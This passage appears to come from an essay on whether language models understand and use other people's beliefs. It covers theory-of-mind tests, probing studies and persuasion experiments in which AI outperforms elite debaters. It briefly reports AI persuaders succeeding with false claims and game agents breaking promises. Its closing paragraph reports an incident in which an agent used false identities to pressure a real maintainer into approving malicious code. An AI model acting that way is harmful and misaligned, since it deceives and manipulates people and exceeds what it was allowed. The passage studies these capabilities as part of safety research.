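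Early tests of how much language models had learned about other minds gave conflicting results. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-4 solved about as many false-belief tasks as six-year-old children. It also describes Ullman (2023), in which GPT-3.5 passed many original tasks but failed slightly altered ones. In one original task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes that it contains chocolate. In the altered version, the bag is transparent, so the person can see the popcorn and has no false belief. Later work traced many of these errors to a poor grasp of the physical world rather than of beliefs. For example, a model that has not encountered a transparent bag may not infer that someone can see through it.

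Those models are now old. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the leading models match people on many theory-of-mind tests, though small changes to a test can still make them fail. It also describes how Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave false-belief stories to two fairly small language models and trained linear probes on their internal activations. The probes could separately recover what the main character believed and what was true in the story. The same approach also worked on tasks the probes had not been trained on, which, according to the book, suggests that these representations influence what the models do.

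This is better evidence that the network models someone's beliefs than a correct answer alone, because it suggests that the network keeps the character's view separate from the facts. But the evidence comes from short stories, whose characters don't respond to the network.

### Stating a belief and using it

Carlsmith requires a system to use its models when it plans. Recent tests suggest that language models often fail to use what they know about someone's beliefs, even when they can state it. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, measure the gap by subtraction:

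$$\Delta_{\text{gap}} = \text{accuracy in identifying mental states} - \text{accuracy in applying them}.$$

One of their benchmarks, SimpleToM, has three questions about each story: what a character knows, what the character will do next, and whether the character's behaviour was reasonable. Suppose a shopper picks up a sealed tin of biscuits that have gone mouldy. She can't know about the mould, so she will probably pay for the tin, and it would be unfair to blame her for buying it. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, identified mental states correctly 99.4% of the time but predicted behaviour correctly only 28.9%.

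Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. Llama did much worse than that, so it was making a systematic mistake. Most likely, it predicted what a fully informed person would do, as if the shopper knew about the mould. An overall score of 51.5% hides both its near-perfect performance on one question and its failures on the others.

A reminder of the character's mental state raised Llama's accuracy in predicting behaviour to 63.2%. Adding a brief round of training on a related question with its answer raised it to 69.7%. The model therefore had much of the necessary knowledge but did not apply it unprompted. Even so, 69.7% is not impressive on a two-option question. Giving Llama solved examples instead raised its accuracy in predicting behaviour to 66.0%, but lowered its accuracy in judging whether behaviour was reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%.

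The gap also depends on the test. On SimpleToM, it ranged from 21.0 to 71.9 percentage points across the three models Saxena and colleagues studied. On OpenToM, it never exceeded 8.5 points, and on a third benchmark, one model did better at applying mental states than at identifying them. All three were small open models, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

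Other studies found similar problems when models had to act. In *Doing Things with Words* (2025), GPT-4o-mini chose actions for characters in simulated everyday scenes. Its choices did not consistently fit what the characters believed, and showed no clear difference between simple and nested beliefs. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) tested 16 models that process images and text on a task that required them to coordinate through nonverbal signals, with 200 trials per model. Instructing a model to reason at a particular level of theory of mind did not reliably change its behaviour as predicted for that level. Most models did not give signals that pointed consistently in one direction, and when signals were usable, their partners did not act on them.

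These results match what contestants saw in Concordia, where agents promised one thing and did another. They are evidence that a language model can describe a person's beliefs without planning around them, but they do not rule out that it could learn to. *Belief Without Behavior* suggests that reinforcement learning with a reward for the outcome of each trial might close the gap. If so, a model could learn about people from text, then learn to use that knowledge through the kind of training used in multi-agent games.

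### Changing people's minds

In research on persuasion, the two kinds of evidence differ in the opposite direction. Language models are very persuasive but may not need much of a model of the person they are persuading. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated it again.

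The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, prepared in advance and earned more if they did well. Later, 43 of them returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. The researchers also tested a version of the AI that they had restricted to roughly human speed and message length:

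| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | 0 |

With the restriction, the AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they found no significant difference between AI and people. The number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor, so false claims seem to have worked too.

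The AI seems to have persuaded people more by giving them a lot of information than by reading them shrewdly. The researchers had instructed it to persuade by providing information. Human persuaders said that in 71% of their conversations they relied more on stories, listening or their partner's values than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the rest. Close attention to the individual may have helped little in a 14-minute chat about policy.

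But the restricted AI still did as well as coached experts, and it was answering what people wrote. The experiments don't show how much answering each person individually mattered. Researchers could test this by sending some participants replies that the AI had written for someone else with the same initial opinion. If these worked just as well, the AI's success would depend little on any model of the particular person.

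The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI by 21.3 pence, compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic. The AI again used a fixed strategy, explaining what each donation would achieve. The result shows that the AI can influence what people do with small sums of money, but not that it had worked out what would persuade each person.

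The effects mostly wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the fundraisers nor the AI had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. A system that planned to gain lasting influence over people would need to anticipate that its effects would fade. None of the experiments required the AI to plan beyond a single conversation.

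AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's account of a cyber test that went wrong, is more suggestive of such planning. During the test, an agent used false identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code, but the institute is not certain when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.
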